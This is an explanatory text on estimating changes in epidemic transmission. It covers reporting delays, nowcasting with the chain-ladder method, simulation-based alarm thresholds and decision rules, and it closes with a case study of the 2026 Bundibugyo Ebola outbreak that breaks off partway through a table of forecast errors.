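One slow laboratory makes transmission appear to fall, then surge, then fall again. The second fall happens because the 250 cases have been added to total infectiousness, so the model predicts many new infections a few days later that don't appear. A seven-day window reduces these swings, but its estimates still range from 0.80 to 1.19.

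To check for a backlog, analysts can look at when the 250 people fell ill. In a real surge, most of them would have fallen ill recently, while in a backlog their onset dates would go back several days. Plotting every case by onset date removes a spike caused by a backlog.

### Right truncation and nowcasting

Counts by onset date are always incomplete for the latest days, and this right truncation looks like a decline. Stewart's *How We Track an Epidemic in Real Time* points out that in the 2026 Bundibugyo outbreak, a patient may already have died or recovered before the case first appears in the data.

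The latest counts can fall well short of their eventual totals even in a good reporting system. In German data on hospital admissions for severe respiratory infections, the first release for each week contained about 75% of the eventual total, and corrections became negligible after three weeks (Wolffram, Bracher and Schienle, 2026, *Integrating nowcasts into an ensemble of data-driven forecasting models for SARI hospitalizations*). If R were 1.2 and a generation lasted a week, counting only 75% of the latest week's admissions would make R look like 0.9.

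A nowcast estimates the missing cases from past delays. Suppose today is Friday and every report arrives within two days of the first symptoms:

| Symptoms began | Reported same day | One day later | Two days later | Total so far |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Monday | 22 | 18 | 10 | 50 |
| Tuesday | 23 | 25 | 12 | 60 |
| Wednesday | 27 | 29 | 14 | 70 |
| Thursday | 33 | 31 | not yet known | 64 |
| Friday | 36 | not yet known | not yet known | 36 |

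The totals seem to show that the outbreak peaked on Wednesday. To correct them, the analyst can:

1. Work out how much a count grows in the first day. From Monday to Thursday, 105 same-day reports became 208 reports a day later, so the count grows by a factor of 1.98.
2. Do the same for the second day. From Monday to Wednesday, 144 reports became 180, a factor of 1.25.
3. Apply these factors to the incomplete days. Thursday's estimate is 64 × 1.25 = 80, and Friday's is 36 × 1.98 × 1.25 = 89.
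4. Repeat the calculation for earlier dates, using only the reports available at the time, and compare the results with the final counts. The typical error shows how wide the uncertainty interval should be.

The corrected series is 50, 60, 70, 80 and 89, so the outbreak is still growing. Friday's figure is the least reliable because the correction multiplies that day's reported cases by about 2.5.

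This is the chain-ladder method, which insurers use to estimate claims that have not yet been reported. Johnson, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *Baseline nowcasting methods for handling delays in epidemiological data*, built a software package for the method and tested it on German COVID-19 admissions. Estimating the delays separately for each weekday reduced the error score by 7%. Taking the delays for children under five from the national data more than doubled that group's error score, probably because their reports arrived sooner than those for other ages. An analyst who borrows delays from another district or an earlier outbreak risks the same kind of error.

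Nowcasts are generally much more accurate than the raw counts. In *Collaborative nowcasting of COVID-19 hospitalization incidences in Germany*, several research teams published daily nowcasts from November 2021 to April 2022. Most of their models reduced the error of the raw counts by roughly 80%, and the best by about 90%. However, most teams ignored delays longer than about 40 days, so their nowcasts for dates two weeks back were still slightly too low. Most of the uncertainty intervals were also too narrow.

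Some forecasters drop the latest data instead. Wolffram and colleagues found that, for short horizons, forecasts based on nowcasts beat those that used the raw counts or left out the latest week.

### What if the delays change?

The chain-ladder method assumes that reporting delays have not changed. Suppose the laboratory in the example slows down on Friday and only 18 same-day reports arrive instead of 36. The nowcast for Friday falls from 89 to 45, which looks like a sharp fall in transmission. The analyst cannot tell from the table whether the laboratory was slow or half as many people fell ill.

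Reporting artefacts distorted the German project's nowcasts several times. In November 2021, overwhelmed hospitals in Saxony fell behind with their reports, and most nowcasts for the state were much too low. After the Easter weekend of 2022, the national nowcasts were too low for a similar reason. In January 2022, officials in Bremen deleted a number of mistaken entries, so nowcasts made just before then were too high.

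The most accurate model assumed instead that a constant share of confirmed cases would need hospital care. This assumption protected it from some reporting problems, but when the milder Omicron variant reduced that share, the model's nowcasts became too high.

*Use of Nowcasting to Estimate Real-Time Transmission Trends During a Measles Outbreak* (Miller, Routledge and colleagues, 2026) describes how the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention ran EpiNow2 on data from an outbreak in South Carolina. In late December 2025, provisional counts seemed to be falling, but they contained about 77% of the final cases for the previous two weeks. The nowcast indicated that the outbreak was probably still growing, and cases later rose rapidly. Partly because of the nowcast, the state had kept its staffing high over the holidays and begun hiring.

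By 6 January, however, the provisional data included only 26% of the cases eventually recorded for the previous two weeks. The state had recorded 223 cases since the outbreak began, and the nowcast estimated the true total at 249, with a 90% interval of 197 to 319. The final count up to that date was 424, so the nowcast accounted for only 26 of the 201 missing cases. It still correctly indicated that the outbreak was growing. Cases peaked a week later, but the nowcasts of 16 and 23 January did not detect the decline. The model first indicated a likely decrease on 27 January.

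The nowcasts for Saxony and South Carolina were both too low during a surge, probably because surges overload the people who do the reporting. Nowcasts may therefore be least reliable when transmission is rising fastest.

One remedy is to let the reporting delays vary, as Günther, Bender and colleagues (2020) did over time and by weekday in *Nowcasting the COVID‐19 pandemic in Bavaria*. *Nowcast-It*, a simpler toolbox, estimates delays from a moving window of past data. Choosing its length involves the same trade-off as choosing the window for R_t. In Johnson and colleagues' German tests, halving the amount of past data raised the error score by 8% and doubling it lowered the score by 6%. No window can reveal a reporting slowdown that has only just begun, so analysts also need to ask the laboratories about current delays.

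### Late reports in a filter

Particle filters usually process each day's data only once. If a hospital sends Monday's count on Wednesday, a standard filter has no step for using it. Some versions reweight the particles, which favours histories that fit Monday's count but doesn't create new ones that fit better.

*Improved Disease Outbreak Detection from Out-of-sequence measurements* (Rosato, Murphy and colleagues, 2025) instead simulates the last few days again. Each day, the filter returns to the start of a fixed window, generates new histories, and weights them by all the counts now available for those days. With a lag of two days, the filter can still use Monday's count if it arrives on Wednesday, but not if it arrives on Thursday. In simulations, this method estimated the probability of an outbreak more accurately than a standard filter and gave fewer false alarms.

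Re-simulation helps when a complete count arrives late. If Monday's count arrives in parts over several days, the model also needs the share that has arrived so far as an input. Otherwise it will fit the low early count as a real decline.

### Report dates and onset dates

Counting cases by report date avoids right truncation, because each day's count is final once the day ends. But as Gostic and colleagues explain, R_t estimates based on these counts lag behind the true values by roughly the mean delay from infection to report.

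Delays also blur the curve. Suppose reports arrive between two and eight days after infection, with a mean of five. Infections from a single day are then spread over seven days of reports. Analysts have tried three ways to undo this:

- Shifting the whole curve back by five days corrects the average timing, but the infections remain spread over seven days.
- Subtracting a random delay from each report makes the blur worse. A report that took eight days might get a delay of two, and the infections end up spread over 13 days.
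- Deconvolution searches for the infection curve that would produce the observed reports. It recovered peaks and troughs best in Gostic and colleagues' simulations, but it is sensitive to errors in the assumed delays.

Subtracting random delays could make a sudden change in transmission look gradual and seem to start earlier than it did.

In a declining epidemic, R_t can look too high because, with reporting delays, today's reports include people who caught the infection when it was more common. Simulations in *Improved estimation of the effective reproduction number with heterogeneous transmission rates* (2025) show this overestimate, as well as underestimates during a resurgence. Accounting for the delays in the model reduced both errors.

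A change in the reporting delay can create a false surge or drop in cases even when the number of people falling ill each day is constant. Suppose the time from onset to report shrinks steadily from ten days to five over ten days of onsets. Those ten days of patients are then reported in five days, so the daily count doubles. If the delay instead lengthens from five days to ten, the same patients are reported over 15 days and the daily count drops by a third.

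Reporting delays can change substantially during an outbreak. In Wuhan, the median time from first symptoms to diagnosis fell from 20 days early in the epidemic to 3 days in its last phase, according to *Spatiotemporal analysis of COVID-19 outbreaks in Wuhan, China*. Pitzer and colleagues consider changing delays the hardest artefact to detect, because test positivity stays about the same. The best check is to plot the delay over time, which requires onset and report dates for individual patients.

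### Weekends and holidays

Fewer people get tested at weekends, and fewer staff record the results, so a single weekend can look like a successful intervention followed by a resurgence. Suppose R is 1 and counts follow the pattern that Barboza and colleagues found in New York, 1.14 times the average on weekdays and 0.63 times at weekends. With the same two-to-four-day generation interval, apparent R is 0.55 on Saturday and Sunday, then 1.5 on Tuesday and Wednesday.

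The weekly pattern in reported cases is easy to recognise because it repeats. To remove it, analysts can compare each day with the same weekday a week earlier, use seven-day windows or estimate a separate factor for each weekday. If the pattern comes only from slow paperwork, it should also disappear when they count cases by onset date.

Public holidays are harder to adjust for because they don't follow the weekly pattern. Germany published no data on severe respiratory infections between Christmas and New Year, so all the admissions from that period appeared late. Contacts also change over holidays, and Miller and colleagues think family gatherings contributed to the surge in South Carolina. A jump in early January can therefore reflect both late reporting and a real rise in transmission.

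### Imported cases

Travellers who caught the infection elsewhere can infect local people, so they belong in total infectiousness. They shouldn't count among the new cases when estimating local R_t, because nobody in the local outbreak infected them. If total infectiousness is 100, local R_t is 0.8 and 30 infected travellers arrive, there are 80 new local cases and 30 imported ones. Counting all 110 as local makes R_t appear to be 1.1.

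A steady flow of imported cases moves apparent R towards 1. Suppose R is 0.8 and 20 infected people arrive in every generation. The outbreak settles at 100 cases per generation, of which 80 are local, and apparent R is 1. A change in arrivals then changes apparent R even if local transmission stays the same. If arrivals double to 40, apparent R jumps to 1.2 and drifts back towards 1. If the government closes the border instead, apparent R drops to 0.8, and an analyst might wrongly credit a local measure introduced the same week.

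Gostic and colleagues note that the common estimators can all account for imported cases and infections caught from animals, provided that someone has identified them. Unidentified imports distort estimates most at the beginning and end of an outbreak, when local cases are few. They also affect estimates for small areas, where even a case from the next district is an import. Travel histories and contact tracing can help identify imports, though tracers often can't establish where someone caught the infection.

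### What can other data add?

Combining these effects gives

expected reports = ρ_t × (R_t × Λ_t + imported infections),

where Λ_t is the total infectiousness of all infections, including those that surveillance missed. Case counts show only the final product. An analyst could explain any series of counts with a constant R of 1 by choosing a suitable reporting fraction for each day. The one firm limit is that the fraction can't exceed 100%. If reported cases rise fiftyfold, better detection can be the whole explanation only if clinics were finding less than 2% of infections at the start.

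Other kinds of data can help identify a reporting artefact because a new testing rule won't usually affect them in the same way. Sherratt, Abbott and colleagues (2021) used EpiNow2 to estimate R_t separately from positive tests, hospital admissions and deaths in England between March and August 2020, in *Exploring surveillance data biases when estimating the reproduction number*. In the North East and Yorkshire, the estimate from admissions fell below 1 on 1 April, but the estimate from positive tests did not do so until 22 April. That three-week gap is longer than the interval between Germany's first and last restrictions in March 2020, so the choice of data could determine which measure seemed to work.

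From 23 May to 8 August, the national R_t based on positive tests was on average 14% higher than the one based on deaths. Expanding testing is unlikely to be the only explanation. Sherratt and colleagues assumed a mean generation interval of 3.6 days, so this period covers about 22 generations. The fraction of infections reported would have had to grow about 17-fold to keep R_t 14% too high for that long, which is possible only if testing found less than 6% of infections in May.

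Sherratt and colleagues suggest that the data sources described different groups of people. The share of positive tests from people under 50 rose from 24% in late March to 77% in late August, while older people still made up most hospital admissions. Transmission may really have been higher among the young, who rarely appear in the death counts. They therefore recommend showing the estimates side by side instead of averaging them.

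Different data sources sometimes give similar estimates of R_t. *Estimates of regional infectivity of COVID-19 in the United Kingdom* applied one method to several kinds of data and found similar values after the first peak, with no systematic difference between estimates based on cases and those based on deaths.

Deaths and hospital admissions depend less on testing than case counts do, but they lag further behind infections and have their own artefacts. Full hospitals may turn patients away, and vaccination reduces deaths even if transmission stays the same. The delays also vary. In the data that Goldwasser used to study fatality rates, the lag from hospital admission to death averaged 18 days but exceeded 30 as the Omicron variant surged.

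Wastewater measurements don't depend on who decides to get tested. Adiga and colleagues found that measurements in Virginia sometimes arrived one or two weeks late, but improved forecasts of hospital admissions even with those delays simulated. However, rain dilutes the samples, and the amount of virus each infected person sheds can change with a new variant.

Random surveys are the most direct way to account for the reporting fraction, because the researchers decide whom to test. *Improving local prevalence estimates of SARS-CoV-2 infections using a causal debiasing framework* used a randomised survey in the United Kingdom to estimate how much more likely infected people were to get tested than uninfected people, and then corrected the local case counts and R_t. *Inferring community transmission of SARS-CoV-2 in the United Kingdom* (McCabe, Danelian and colleagues, 2024) used another national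 survey to keep estimating R_t when the country scaled down routine surveillance. Surveys work well only when infection is common. If 50 people in a city of a million are infected, a survey of 10,000 residents will probably find none of them.

Virus genomes are more useful in a small outbreak. If the genomes from a sudden group of cases are nearly identical, the cases probably belong to one recent chain of transmission. If the genomes fall on several distant branches of the virus's family tree, the cases more likely came from separate introductions or from long chains that surveillance had missed. But sequencing takes time, and because laboratories often sequence samples from only some districts, the genomes can be as unrepresentative as the case counts.

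## How should an analyst test for a shift in a running outbreak?

An analyst who tries enough windows, data sources and change dates will usually find a combination in which transmission seems to have changed. It therefore helps to make most of the choices before looking at the counts. A reasonable order is:

1. State the change of interest and the smallest size that would matter.
2. Save every data vintage.
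3. Write down the models, the scores and the alarm rule.
4. Correct the latest counts for late reports.
5. Simulate outbreaks without a change to set the alarm threshold, then outbreaks with a change to see how often and how quickly the test detects it.
6. Run the test.
7. Try to make any alarm disappear.

### What to settle in advance

To be testable, the question of whether transmission has changed needs a direction, a size and a period. For example, an analyst could test whether R_t has risen above 1.2 and stayed there for two weeks. The size should come from a decision that the test will inform. A hospital might be able to cope as long as cases take at least three weeks to double. If the generation interval is exactly five days, that limit corresponds to an R_t of about 1.18. A rise from 1.0 to 1.3 would then exceed what the hospital can handle, while a rise to 1.05 would make little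 difference to it.

The analyst also needs a dated copy of every data release. *An open repository of real-time COVID-19 indicators* describes a repository that stores two dates with each value: the date of the events and the date the repository issued the figure. If the count for 3 March were 12 in the release of 5 March and 19 in the release of 12 March, the repository would keep both. Many original sources have no accessible record of their revisions, so a release that nobody saved may be lost.

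Forecasts are worth saving too. During the Ebola epidemic, Funk and colleagues kept their full forecast distributions only for Western Area, partly to save storage space, so they couldn't later evaluate their forecasts for other areas. They recommend planning the evaluation before making any forecasts.

Some research teams register such plans publicly. Bracher, Wolffram and colleagues (2021) did this for forecasts during the second wave in *A pre-registered short-term forecasting study of COVID-19 in Germany and Poland*. *Collaborative nowcasting of COVID-19 hospitalization incidences in Germany* followed a protocol deposited on 23 November 2021 and lists the deviations from it in a table. A new outbreak will probably force some deviations, and a dated plan lets readers judge whether they were reasonable.

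The plan should state how success will be measured, because the best alarm rule depends on it. *DESA* (2025), a software package that looks for epidemics in school absences, shows this with simulated epidemics in which surveillance reports only 2% of cases, a week late. The best alarm threshold was 0.1, 0.25 or 0.4, depending on how the package scored the alarms.

### Correcting for late reports

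The analyst can either nowcast the latest counts or leave them out. *A renewal-equation approach to estimating Rt and infectious disease case counts* describes the common practice of separating a "trusted period", when counts are nearly complete, from the recent days that need extrapolation. Leaving out the recent days is simpler but slower. *Increasing situational awareness through nowcasting of the reproduction number* found that nowcasting cut the median lag in estimating R from 13 days to 8 in a test on 18 months of Italian COVID-19 data.

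A nowcast also adds uncertainty, which the test needs to include. *Real-time forecasting of data revisions in epidemic surveillance streams* (Tang, Rumack and colleagues, 2025) uses past revisions to forecast a distribution for each final count. The analyst can draw many possible series from these distributions and run the test on each. If the alarm appears in only half of them, it depends on cases not yet reported.

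Sometimes the latest case counts come from a different source than the earlier ones. For Ebola in Sierra Leone, Funk and colleagues had quick situation reports and a cleaner but slower patient database. They used the database for earlier weeks and the situation reports for the most recent ones, switching at the latest week in which the database count was at least as high as the situation report count. The two sources can count cases differently, so the switch could look like a change in transmission, and any simulation of the analysis should include it.

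### Simulating outbreaks with no change

Standard formulas for an alarm threshold can produce more false alarms than intended, even for well-behaved data. *Detection of influenza-like illness aberrations by directly monitoring Pearson residuals* tested its method on simulated data and found that thresholds meant to give false-alarm rates of 2.5% and 0.5% gave about 3.6% and about 1.1%.

A safer approach is to run the whole analysis on simulated outbreaks in which R never changes and see how high the scores get. In *gridcp*, a software package for detecting changes in data streams, Moen, Nielsen and colleagues (2026) record the highest score in each simulated stream and set the threshold so that only 5% of these highest scores exceed it. This threshold accounts for repeated testing and for the search over change dates, because both raise the highest score.

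More simulations tend to make the threshold more accurate. With 1,000, a threshold meant to give a 5% false alarm rate could easily give anything from 3.6% to 6.4%. With 20,000, the number Moen and colleagues used in their example, the range is 4.7% to 5.3%.

The simulated outbreaks should resemble the real one in everything except any change in transmission. The analyst first fits a constant R and the overdispersion to data from before the monitoring period, then draws slightly different values for each simulation to reflect the uncertainty in that fit. The simulation should generate infections first, then randomly select which ones clinics report. *Simulation-based inference of the time-dependent reproduction number* found that ignoring this randomness can make estimates of R_t too precise. Each report also needs a realistic delay, and each weekly analysis may use only the reports that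 would have arrived by then.

With a constant R of 1.3, some simulated outbreaks will die out and others will grow very large. To match the observed case numbers, the analyst can take each week's total infectiousness from the real data and simulate only the new cases. This shortcut ignores the later infections that a chance cluster would cause, so its results are worth comparing with those from full simulations.

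As a simplified example, suppose total infectiousness is 100 a week, R is known to be 1.3, and the counts have three times the Poisson variance. An analyst calculates an ordinary Poisson z score each week for 20 weeks. With the usual threshold of 1.96, each week has a 26% chance of a false alarm, and at least one false alarm in the 20 weeks is almost certain. The analyst would need a threshold of 5.2 to reduce the chance of any false alarm over the 20 weeks to 5%.

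The weeks in this example are independent, so a formula gives the answer and the analyst can use it to check the simulation code. In a real analysis, successive scores share data and depend on nowcasts, and there is rarely a usable formula. The full procedure looks like this:

```
repeat 20,000 times:
    draw R and the overdispersion from the early fit
    simulate infections with constant R, then reports with delays
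    for each week of monitoring:
        take only the reports available that week
        nowcast, refit and calculate the score
    save the highest score
threshold = value exceeded by 5% of the highest scores

repeat 20,000 times:
    simulate again, but change R on a random date
    run the same weekly analysis
    save the date of the first score above the threshold
power = share of changes detected in time
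delay = alarm date minus change date
```

Some software instead sets the average time until a false alarm, which is less suitable for a single outbreak. Moen and colleagues show that the time until a false alarm roughly follows an exponential distribution, so even with an average of 100 weeks, there is an 18% chance of a false alarm in the first 20 weeks.

They also offer a way to create no-change streams by recombining blocks of real data. This requires a stretch of data known to contain no change, which a new outbreak may not have. Raw counts would also be unsuitable, because they rise and fall with the epidemic even when R is constant. With 60 days of data, the default block is three days long, which would break up any weekly reporting pattern.

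Computing time can be a problem. Simulating 20,000 outbreaks with 20 weekly refits each requires 400,000 fits. On one processor core, these take about nine days at two seconds per fit and about 15 years at 20 minutes per fit. A fast method is therefore a sensible choice for the alarm, with slower models kept for checking it.

### Planting a change

The second half of the procedure shows what the test can detect. In the simplified example, R now falls from 1.3 to 1.0. The analyst can test each week separately or add up the cases in blocks of four weeks:

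| Cases in each test | Threshold | Chance of detecting the fall within four weeks |
|---|---|---|
| One week | 5.2 | 16% |
| Four weeks | 4.4 | 70% |

Both rules have a 5% chance of at least one false alarm in 20 weeks. The second is much more powerful because it combines the evidence from several weeks, but it can't give an alarm before the block ends. The 70% figure is for a block that begins just when R falls. A fall in the middle of a block is harder to detect, so the change date should vary between simulations.

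A single average delay can mislead. In one example, Moen and colleagues compute the average by leaving out alarms before the change and giving undetected changes the longest possible delay. It is clearer to report the share of early false alarms, the share of missed changes and the median delay for the rest.

The simulated outbreaks should also include some problems that the test doesn't model, such as a gradual change, a cleared backlog or a few districts with different values of R. Johnson and Pedersen generated their epidemics from the same type of model as their filter, with the noise level that the filter assumed, so their delays are closer to a best case than to what analysts should expect in practice.

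### Replaying past vintages

Simulations contain only the problems that the analyst thought of. To find others, the analyst can rerun the whole analysis for each earlier week, using the data as they stood at the time, and record whether it gives an alarm.

Using revised data instead would make the method look better than it is. As in the earlier example of German hospital admissions, a first release with only 75% of the cases can make an R of 1.2 look like 0.9. An analyst at the time would have seen a decline, even though the growth is visible immediately in the revised data. Revised data can also hide false alarms, because the errors that would have caused them have already been corrected.

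McDonald, Bien and colleagues (2021), in *Can auxiliary indicators improve COVID-19 forecasting and hotspot prediction?*, measured this effect in 306 US hospital regions between June and December 2020. They forecast case rates and predicted which regions would see cases rise by at least 25% in a week. Using finalised data instead of the data available at the time made performance look up to 10% better and changed the ranking of the models. Two indicators based on insurance claims performed about equally well on finalised data, but the one with smaller revisions did better on the data available at the time.

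Case counts were harder to handle than insurance claims because their revisions were erratic. Around Charlotte, North Carolina, a spike in the case rate stayed in the data until a major correction on 19 October 2020, which also changed earlier values. An analyst who tests a method only on the corrected data won't see how it would have reacted to that spike.

Smoothing can also introduce later information. Mellor, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *Recommendations for the analysis of leading indicators in epidemic surveillance*, warn against smoothing that uses data from after the date in question. For example, a centred seven-day average for Wednesday includes the counts up to Saturday, so a replay that uses it could detect a change three days too early.

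Finalised data are still useful for measuring how much the poor quality of early data worsens a model's performance. An analyst can test the model on both and compare the results. *Assessing the utility of COVID-19 case reports as a leading indicator* used finalised data to see how models would perform if the final counts were available immediately. *Real-time estimation of disease activity in emerging outbreaks using internet search information* tested its models both on data assumed to be accurate and on the partial reports available during five outbreaks.

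If nobody saved earlier versions of the data, the analyst can approximate them by removing recent data according to the usual delays. Mellor and colleagues cite a study that removed the last four days of wastewater measurements. This reproduces normal delays, but not unexpected backlogs or corrections. The analyst also can't learn much about the test's power from a replay, because one outbreak contains few real changes and their true dates are unknown.

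### Trying to make an alarm disappear

When the test gives an alarm, the analyst should repeat it under other reasonable assumptions. The most useful checks are:

- **Districts.** Leave out one district at a time. If the alarm depends on a single district, the change may be local, or that district's laboratory may have a problem.
- **Data streams.** Repeat the test with onset dates, hospital admissions, deaths or wastewater.
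- **Window length.** A longer window should show a real change later and more gradually, but the change shouldn't vanish once the window has had time to fill.
- **Generation interval.** Try the shortest and longest plausible intervals. The size of the change will vary, but its direction should usually stay the same.
- **Recent data and large clusters.** Leave out the last week, then the largest known cluster.

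Testing each district separately carries a greater risk of false alarms than leaving out one district at a time. By mid-July 2026, the Bundibugyo outbreak had affected 45 health zones, according to *Rapid Geographic Expansion, Decelerating Growth, and Six-Month Scenario Projections*. Testing every zone weekly at the 5% level would produce about two false alarms a week even if transmission had not changed.

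Before looking at other data streams, the analyst should predict when a change in transmission would appear in each. If cases are typically reported a week after infection and deaths occur after three weeks, a fall in transmission should affect cases first and deaths about two weeks later. If both series drop on the same reporting date, a reporting problem is the more likely cause. Wastewater estimates should also be checked against estimates made with later data. *Real-time estimation of pathogen transmission dynamics from wastewater* does this by refitting its model whenever new measurements arrive and checking whether the original intervals contain the later estimates.

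Software packages can disagree about the date of a change for trivial reasons. *A vision for estimation of the instantaneous reproductive number* reports that packages number the days of an outbreak differently, and that their documentation often doesn't make clear whether an R_t estimate is assigned to the middle of its smoothing window. An analyst who compares packages should first run them on simulated data with a known change date.

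The checks can also reject real changes. If a real change passes each of five independent checks 90% of the time, it passes all five only 59% of the time. A test with 60% sensitivity would then detect only 35% of real changes after the checks. The analyst can measure this loss by running the checks on the simulated outbreaks with a planted change, and should decide in advance which failures would count against an alarm. For example, a score that drops from just above the threshold to just below it should hardly count as a failure.

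### How likely is a change after an alarm?

Even when a test's false-alarm rate is only 5%, an alarm can be more likely to be wrong than right. Suppose there is a 5% chance of a change in any given week, and the test detects 60% of changes in the week they happen. In 1,000 weeks there are about 50 changes, and the test detects about 30 of them. The other 950 weeks produce about 48 false alarms. Only 30 of the 78 alarms are real, so an alarm has about a 39% chance of being right, not 95%.

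| Weekly chance of a change | Sensitivity | Weekly false-alarm rate | Chance of a change after an alarm | Chance of a change after no alarm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 60% | 5% | 11% | 0.4% |
| 5% | 60% | 5% | 39% | 2% |
| 20% | 60% | 5% | 75% | 10% |
| 5% | 30% | 0.26% | 86% | 4% |

The 20% figure might apply just after a government imposes a lockdown. The last row corresponds to a 5% chance of any false alarm in 20 independent weeks. Its higher threshold lowers the test's sensitivity, so it misses most changes when they happen, but an alarm is much stronger evidence of a change.

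The analyst has to judge the weekly chance of a change, so it is best to show the result for several values. Simulation studies often include many changes, which can make alarms look more reliable than they are. *Real-time monitoring of COVID-19 dynamics using automated trend fitting and anomaly detection* reports "precision", the share of alarms that are correct, for simulations of steady epidemics, relapses, flare-ups and lockdowns. A test with 60% sensitivity and a 5% false-alarm rate has a precision of 92% if half the simulated days contain a change, but only 39% if changes happen in one week out of 20.

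Reporting artefacts further lower the probability that an alarm reflects a real change, unless the simulated false-alarm rate already includes them. If backlogs are as common as real changes and just as likely to cause an alarm, the probability falls from 39% to 29%. Ruling out a backlog brings it back to about 40%.

A second alarm the following week would raise the probability of a real change from 39% to about 88% if the two tests were independent. They usually share data, so the true probability is lower. The analyst can estimate it from the simulations by counting how often two alarms in a row occur with and without a change.

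### When is it worth acting?

We can turn the earlier comparison between acting too early and too late into a formula. If acting needlessly costs N, and failing to act on a real change until later costs L, then acting has the lower expected cost when

probability of a change > N / (N + L).

If an alarm has a 39% chance of being right, it is worth acting on when delay would do at least 1.6 times as much harm as acting needlessly. Suppose the alarm is for a rise in transmission, and responding late would do four times as much harm as tightening restrictions needlessly. The threshold for acting is then 20%, so officials should act at 39%. If the alarm is for a fall, and relaxing restrictions wrongly would do four times as much harm as keeping them another week, the threshold is 80% and officials should wait.

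The argument for acting early is strongest when case numbers are growing. *Multi-Stream Quickest Change Detection* describes a penalty that grows exponentially with the delay in raising an alarm. If each generation is 1.5 times as large as the last, this penalty rises from 1 for an immediate alarm to 2.5 for a delay of one generation and 8.1 for a delay of three. Parag and Donnelly argue that because a resurgence is inherently slow to detect, early responses may be justified even if they cause some false alarms. They cite New Zealand's and Australia's COVID-19 policies as examples of this cautious approach.

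On the other hand, *A Bayesian spatio‐temporal approach for real‐time detection of disease outbreaks* notes that frequent false alarms are expensive and make the public distrust the system. It considers a rule that requires the probability of an outbreak to stay above a threshold for several days in a row. Waiting is most attractive when better information will arrive soon. If onset dates due next week will settle the question, L covers only one week's delay and may be small.

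Officials can also respond in stages. At a 20% probability of a shift, it may be worth calling the laboratories, sending investigators to a district or asking hospitals to prepare extra beds. Closing schools might require 70%. Parag and Donnelly note that any detection threshold implies a judgement about the consequences of acting or waiting, so it is better to make that judgement openly than to use the conventional 5% by default.

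### How to word the result

The analyst can usually choose between three conclusions:

- **Change supported.** The score passed the threshold fixed in advance, and the alarm survived the main checks. For example: "Data released on 14 June support a fall in R_t of 0.2 to 0.4 in late May. Cases by onset date and hospital admissions both show it."
- **Change not supported.** There was no convincing alarm, although the test had a good chance of detecting a change that mattered. For example: "We found no evidence of a fall in R_t. The test would have detected a fall of 0.3 about 85% of the time."
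- **Not testable with these data.** For example: "At current case numbers, the test would detect a fall of 0.3 only 16% of the time, so we cannot say whether transmission has changed."

An alarm that disappears after a correction doesn't always belong in the second category. If removing a backlog also removes most of the recent cases, the remaining data may have too little statistical power to detect a change. Even thousands of cases may not be enough if a new testing rule began the same week as a lockdown and no other data stream can separate their effects. In both situations, the analyst should report that the change is not testable and say which extra data would make it testable.

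## What did repeated refitting show in the 2026 Bundibugyo Ebola outbreak?

The Democratic Republic of the Congo declared an outbreak of Bundibugyo virus disease, a form of Ebola with no licensed vaccine, on 15 May 2026. By August it was the second-largest Ebola epidemic on record. Successive estimates suggested that its growth slowed from May to mid-July, surged in late July and stopped in late August, but only part of this pattern is good evidence about transmission.

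### The course of the outbreak

The country's public health institute published a situation report almost every day. The table shows laboratory-confirmed cases by the date of the report.

| Date | Confirmed cases so far | New cases per day since the previous date |
|---|---|---|
| 14 May | 8 | – |
| 30 June | 1,406 | 30 |
| 14 July | 2,073 | 48 |
| 30 July | 3,605 | 96 |
| 13 August | 4,566 | 69 |
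| 26 August | 5,794 | 94 |
| 10 September | 7,022 | 82 |
| 23 September | 7,890 | 67 |
| 14 November | 11,376 | 67 |
| 2 December | 12,550 | 65 |

The November total comes from Global.health's *Ebola BVD* (2026), which compiles official and unofficial reports, and the December total comes from WHO's *Ebola disease caused by Bundibugyo virus* (2026).

The earliest case counts mostly reflect how fast laboratories were catching up. McCabe, Ebbarnezh and colleagues (2026) estimated that 400 to 900 people had fallen ill by 20 May, when laboratories had confirmed fewer than 100 cases. They got similar estimates from two methods, one based on infected travellers found in Uganda and the other on suspected deaths. Confirmed counts were low partly because the first tests targeted a different Ebola virus (ABC News, *Experts warn of wider spread as Ebola outbreak reaches plateau*, 2026).

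In the first few days of reporting, the confirmed total rose from 8 to 51, doubling every day and a half. With a generation interval of 15 days, roughly the West African estimate, the fixed-interval formula would put R at about 1,000. That is implausibly high for Ebola, so the early rise partly reflects a testing backlog being cleared, and any slowdown measured from that starting point partly reflects the end of the backlog.

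### Why did the doubling time lengthen?

In a preprint posted on 18 August, researchers used 53 situation reports from 14 May to 14 July and fitted a separate straight line to the logarithm of the cumulative case count in each of three periods. The doubling time was 8.9 days from 29 May to 10 June, 19.5 days for the rest of June, and 25.1 days from 30 June to 14 July. The daily growth rate fell by 64%, from 0.078 in the first period to 0.028 in the last.

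The doubling time of a cumulative count can lengthen even when the number of new cases a day stays the same, because the count's growth rate is the number of new cases divided by all the cases so far. If an outbreak has 50 new cases a day, its total grows by 5% a day when it reaches 1,000 and by 2.5% a day when it reaches 2,000. The doubling time calculated from these rates rises from 14 days to 28.

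Daily cases were rising while the doubling time lengthened. The preprint's totals imply about 34 new cases a day from 13 to 23 June and about 50 a day from 3 to 14 July. This increase of nearly half in three weeks corresponds to an R of about 1.3, assuming a 15-day interval. The rise is unlikely to be due to chance, because it is about 3.2 standard errors even with three times the Poisson variance.

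The team warned that cumulative counts are correlated from day to day and that the outbreak had not started to decline. But Infection Control Today's *What Outbreak Metrics Can and Cannot Tell Us* (2026) calls doubling time the most reliable of its measures, because it needs no model and no assumption about the time between infections. The arithmetic does need neither, but a doubling time calculated from cumulative totals lengthens whenever daily cases grow more slowly than the total, so a growing outbreak can look as if it is coming under control.

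### Four refits that were all too low

The preprint's main projection used a Gompertz curve:

total cases by day t = K × exp(−b × e^(−rt))

K is the final size of the outbreak, b sets the starting point, and r controls how quickly growth slows. The curve's growth rate is b × r × e^(−rt), which shrinks by the same percentage every day. In the best fit, r was 0.034, which halves the growth rate about every 20 days, so growth can't stay at a steady rate for long.

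The Gompertz curve fitted the past totals better than the exponential, logistic and Richards curves. Its estimate of the outbreak's final size was 3,512 cases, but the actual total had passed that by 30 July, 16 days after the last data point.

To test the forecasts, the team refitted the curve using only the data up to each of four earlier dates and projected the total for 14 July. In this table, the first three columns after the date come from the preprint, and the last two are calculated from its case totals. The final column is based on daily cases staying at their latest average.

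| Forecast origin | Days ahead | Forecast total | Error in total | Error in new cases | Error in total if daily cases stayed level |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 22 June | 22 | 1,514 | −27.0% | about −56% | about −9% |
| 27 June | 17 | 1,620 | −21.9% | −57% | −7% |
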